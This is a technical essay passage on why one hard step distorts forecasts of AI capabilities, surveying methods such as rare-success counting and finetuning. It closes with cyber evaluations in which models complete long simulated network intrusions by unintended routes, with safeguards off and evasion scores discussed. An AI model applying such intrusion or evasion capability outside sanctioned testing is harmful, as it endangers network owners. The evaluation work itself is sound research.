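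Changing the context worked better than adding votes. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The LEAD method therefore has the model predict eight moves at a time when the first votes disagree, and combines predictions that start from the current position and the one before it. For o4-mini, this raised the success rate with 12 pieces from 16% to 56%, using about 4.4 times as many tokens as simple voting.

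An average error rate can't tell a developer whether such steps exist. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for a very large committee whose members' errors have a common cause. Applied to the steps of a task, it gives the share of steps on which unlimited voting finds the correct answer:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is the average step success rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the share of the variation between attempts that comes from the step itself. (The formula assumes normally distributed variation and a single wrong answer per step.) With p = 90% and ρ = 0.25, the share is 99.5%, so a chain of 1,000 steps would contain about five on which more votes make failure more likely. With the same average and ρ = 0.05, even a chain of a million steps would probably contain none.

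## Tests of extrapolation: when a hard step makes forecasts wrong

Forecasts of what larger models will be able to do usually start from how often earlier models completed a task or how well they did on its parts. A hard step can make such a forecast too high or too low. While models still fail the step, their progress on the other parts makes success on the whole task look closer than it is. Once a model masters the step, a forecast based on past failures turns out far too low.

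### Five generations of one model

Suppose a developer trains five generations of a model, each ten times larger than the last, and tests them on a task with ten independent steps. On nine of the steps, the error rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 per generation, following a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The tenth step succeeds 0.1% of the time in the first four generations and 90% of the time in the fifth.

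| Generation | Error on each of nine steps | Success on the tenth step | Average step success rate | Average raised to the tenth power | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 3.7% | 0.013% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 84.3% | 18% | 0.056% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 29% | 0.083% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 33% | 0.094% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90% | 98.8% | 88.8% | 88.4% |

Someone who knows only the average step score might naturally estimate end-to-end success by raising that average to the tenth power. In generation 4, this estimate is about 350 times too high. In generation 5, it is almost exactly right because the ten steps have similar scores. A forecaster who checked the method only on generation 5 would therefore have good reason to trust it.

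### Why the average is never too pessimistic

The estimate can't fall below the product of the step success rates. Let the rates be p₁, …, pₙ. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n ≤ ln((p₁ + … + pₙ) / n).

Multiplying both sides by n and taking exponentials gives

p₁ × … × pₙ ≤ ((p₁ + … + pₙ) / n)ⁿ.

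This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which also holds when a rate is zero. The left side is end-to-end success and the right side is the forecast. They are equal only if every step has the same success rate.

Ordinary differences between steps cause little forecast error. If five steps succeed 95% of the time and five succeed 85% of the time, the forecast is 34.9% and the product is 34.3%. A single very weak step can cause a large error. With nine perfect steps and one that always fails, the forecast is 35%, although the task never succeeds. As more perfect steps are added, the forecast approaches 37% (1/e).

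The proof requires conditional step success rates. With rates from separate tests, actual success can exceed the forecast, as it did in *APIFlow-Bench*.

### Other ways to misread the same task

If the developer runs each generation 100 times, there is a 78% chance of seeing no success in the first four generations. By generation 4, the error rate on nine of the steps has fallen about 32-fold, but a developer who sees no successes could easily conclude that the models aren't improving at the task. If someone fixed the tenth step, generation 1 would complete the task 13% of the time and generation 4 would complete it 94% of the time.

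More attempts would reveal some growth, but extrapolating from it would also produce wrong forecasts. End-to-end success rises about fourfold from generation 1 to generation 2. At that pace, it would reach 1% in generation 4, ten times the actual rate. The early growth came entirely from the nine easier steps, which could never lift success above 0.1% on their own. A more careful forecaster would notice that growth was slowing and predict about 0.1% for generation 5. That forecast would be too low by a factor of almost 900, because nothing in the record reflects progress on the tenth step.

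Even a forecaster who correctly expects generation 5 to learn the tenth step may overlook another hard step after it. Suppose the task has an eleventh step that succeeds 5% of the time. Generation 5 would then complete the task 4% of the time instead of 88%. Forecasters could learn almost nothing about this step from full runs of generation 4, since only about one attempt in 1,000 reaches it. They could find the problem by starting the model after the tenth step, as milestone tests do.

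A forecast can also be too low because someone removes the hard step. If the tenth step is an exact calculation, a program that does it perfectly would raise the success rate of generation 3 from 0.083% to 83%, with no further training. Even a much less reliable alternative can make a large difference. In generation 4, a route that avoids the tenth step and works one time in five would succeed about 200 times as often as the usual route.

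### Counting rare successes

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many people took emergent abilities as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do. Hu and colleagues suspected that the tests were too coarse to show early progress. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question until it gets a chosen number of correct answers, r, often only one or two. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect extremely rare successes. It would easily measure the success rate of generation 1 in the example, which is about one in 7,500 attempts.

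They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the power-law formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest model. They did this in two ways, either fitting a single curve to the average over a test or fitting a curve to each question and averaging the predictions. For questions on which the small models had too few successes, they also used the models' loss on the correct answer.

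| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The errors in the table are relative to the actual rate. Separate curves worked better on three of the four tests, but worse on Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a row of emoji. Researchers often cite Emoji Movie as an example of an emergent ability.

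The 0.05% result is impressive but partly lucky. It is the best of four results, and estimates based on one or two correct answers per question are so noisy that chance alone could cause a larger error. The forecasts also covered a short distance, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for fitting. It took about 2.6 times the training computation because the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. All the success rates were 6% or less, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can predict a rise to reliable performance.

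Hu and colleagues also measured eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement accelerated relative to the power law, and they cited these curves as evidence against multi-step reasoning as a cause of emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves.

A single abrupt step can still produce acceleration. In the five-generation example, ln(−ln success) falls by 0.25 in total from generation 1 to generation 4, then by 4.0 from generation 4 to generation 5. The first four generations match the prediction of the theorem on multi-step tasks, with no sign of the later drop. Counting rare successes can show that a small model has begun to improve, but not whether the improvement comes from the hard step.

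The researchers made no forecasts for the five accelerating tasks. They warn that a curve fitted to early progress may fail if a stronger mechanism takes over in larger models.

### Finetuning as an early warning

Another approach is to train a small model on the task and see whether it starts to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this idea to predict when models that still score near chance will begin to do better. Finetuning is further training on examples of a particular task. They used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and plotted accuracy against pretraining loss, L. They described each curve as a flat line followed by a straight slope:

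accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the accuracy before any improvement, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. After finetuning, improvement started at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model. More finetuning examples moved the starting point further. With D examples, it followed

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants to be estimated.

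Snell and colleagues estimated the constants from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored near chance without finetuning. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when a model would begin to improve without finetuning. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms).

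The researchers left out the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early the method works. The table shows how much more computation was used to train the earliest model that had begun to improve than the best model used for a successful forecast.

| Test | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
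| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold |

On GSM8K, one forecast failed, probably because of noise, although an earlier one had succeeded. The standard for success was also fairly generous. In a separate experiment with LLaMA 2 models, a difference of 0.15 nats corresponded to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to nearly a threefold difference in model size.

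That experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that improvement would most likely start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

The results are good evidence that a model scoring near chance can still provide useful information about the next model. But if scale in the five-generation example means training computation, each generation is a tenfold increase, and a 4.3-fold lead covers only about two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. Finetuning generation 4 might therefore have given no warning of the jump in generation 5. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but for abilities that had already begun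 to improve.

The method also predicts only where the rise starts, not how steep it will be or how far it will go. Finetuning on whole tasks can improve several steps at once, so an early rise doesn't show which step was holding the model back. Snell and colleagues suggest that finetuning may work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

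Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that opposing trends on easy and hard questions can keep an average score flat. They grouped the questions in six multiple-choice tests by difficulty, measured by the probability that models below the scale where scores jump gave to the correct option. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled until both turned upwards, and the total score then rose steeply.

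One hard question in MMLU asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, smaller models gave this option a probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. To answer correctly, a model must notice the negation. Until it does, knowing more physics makes its answer worse, so progress on one step can even lower the score.

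Wu and Lo sorted questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the jump. To make a forecast, they extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the steep rise, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to all the questions together did not. On arithmetic, the single curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

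This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers used the full results to decide which models to leave out, identifying the start of the jump by eye. They fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy questions and a second-degree one to the hard questions because they expected those shapes. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for the easy group and too low for the hard group, and averaging the two reduced the error.

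Grouping the questions by difficulty may also create part of the pattern. If the smallest models guess on nearly every question, the hardest group will tend to contain questions on which somewhat larger models do worse than guessing. Performance in that group is then likely to fall and later recover as models grow. Wu and Lo caution that other emergent abilities may not show these opposing trends. Because their groups consist of whole questions, they would not reveal a weak step that easy and hard questions share.

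### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work gives little reason to expect one formula to work for every task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The other 61% include tasks on which larger models do worse, so they are not all cases of a hard step.

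*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this variety of trends as a major obstacle to forecasting, and notes that extrapolation remains difficult even with carefully chosen scores. Training after the main pretraining run makes forecasts less certain still. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), such training often draws out abilities that a model already has, so models with similar pretraining computation can perform very differently. That paper therefore estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of computation instead of the average. This is sensible for a task with a hard step, because if a developer finds a way to teach the step without a larger model, the average over older models becomes a poor guide to what is possible.

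Some researchers look inside the network for signs that a particular ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does this for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Across training runs that differed only in random seed, when an internal precursor formed correlated at 0.977 with when the ability emerged. The precursor gave a median warning of 975 training updates. A rule based on the loss, chosen to perform as well as possible, had the same correlation but gave only 50 updates of warning.

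The study also included runs in which changes to the training data or architecture prevented the ability from developing. These runs show how often the precursor gives a false alarm, which successful runs alone cannot show. A formula based only on training settings, like the one for batch size and context length, predicts the same time for every seed, so it can't explain any of the differences between these runs.

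For weakest links, this approach has the advantage of measuring the limiting ability itself instead of a total dominated by other steps. But researchers have to know what to look for, and induction heads are among the best-understood structures in language models. The forecasts also concern timing within a training run rather than model size.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests forecasts for newer models more directly. When models all score near the maximum on a test, their written solutions may still differ in ways that reveal ability. The researchers had language models compare pairs of these solutions, then used the results to predict, about six months ahead, how newer models would do on other tests.

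The method often worked for models more capable than those used to calibrate it. However, it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models released in early 2025, which had improved sharply. Developers had also trained these models differently from the earlier ones. A method that works during steady growth can therefore fail when developers change how they train models. The size of the error does not show whether the new training removed one obstacle in mathematics or improved many steps together.

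### The cyber trend that 2026 models broke

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

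For the February estimate, AISI used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

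It is uncertain how far these models exceeded the trend. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and when a model never fails on the available tasks, the results give little information about where it would start to fail. Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI has few measurements of how long people take on them. The trend before Mythos Preview was fairly stable. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. AISI fitted the trend to past results and did not offer it as a prediction. In May, AISI considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of faster growth.

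Overcoming a weakest link would lengthen the tasks that the new models can complete, but so would a lower risk of failure at every step, so the break alone doesn't show which happened. To show that one step was responsible, researchers would need the success rate for each step before and after the break.

The token budget can limit results here too, as on the cyber ranges. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. But a larger budget can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, because they had the same 2.5-million-token limit as earlier models. They may have needed fewer tokens for the same work, though.

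A more abrupt change came later in the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a new simulated network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

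The designers had not planted any route into the network, and the models found routes that AISI had not intended. A forecast based on a fixed list of steps would have been of little use, because nobody knew in advance which steps a successful attack would require. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A head start can remove a required step, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if the older model had the same head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also switched off for the test.

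In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, compares the same two generations on shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It also solved a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

Modest gains like these can produce a large jump on a long task. If an attack had 30 independent steps and the success rate on each rose from 85% to 100%, end-to-end success would rise from 0.8% to 100%, even if no step were harder than the rest. There could also be one kind of task that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed and GPT-6 Astra almost always completed, and these averages would not show it.

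Evasion was the lowest of the three scores and hardly differed between the models, at 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who treated the lowest score as the weakest link would have expected little progress on whole attacks. Avoiding detection may hardly have mattered on Zero Energy because no defenders were watching, but it could become the limiting step on a network with an active security team.
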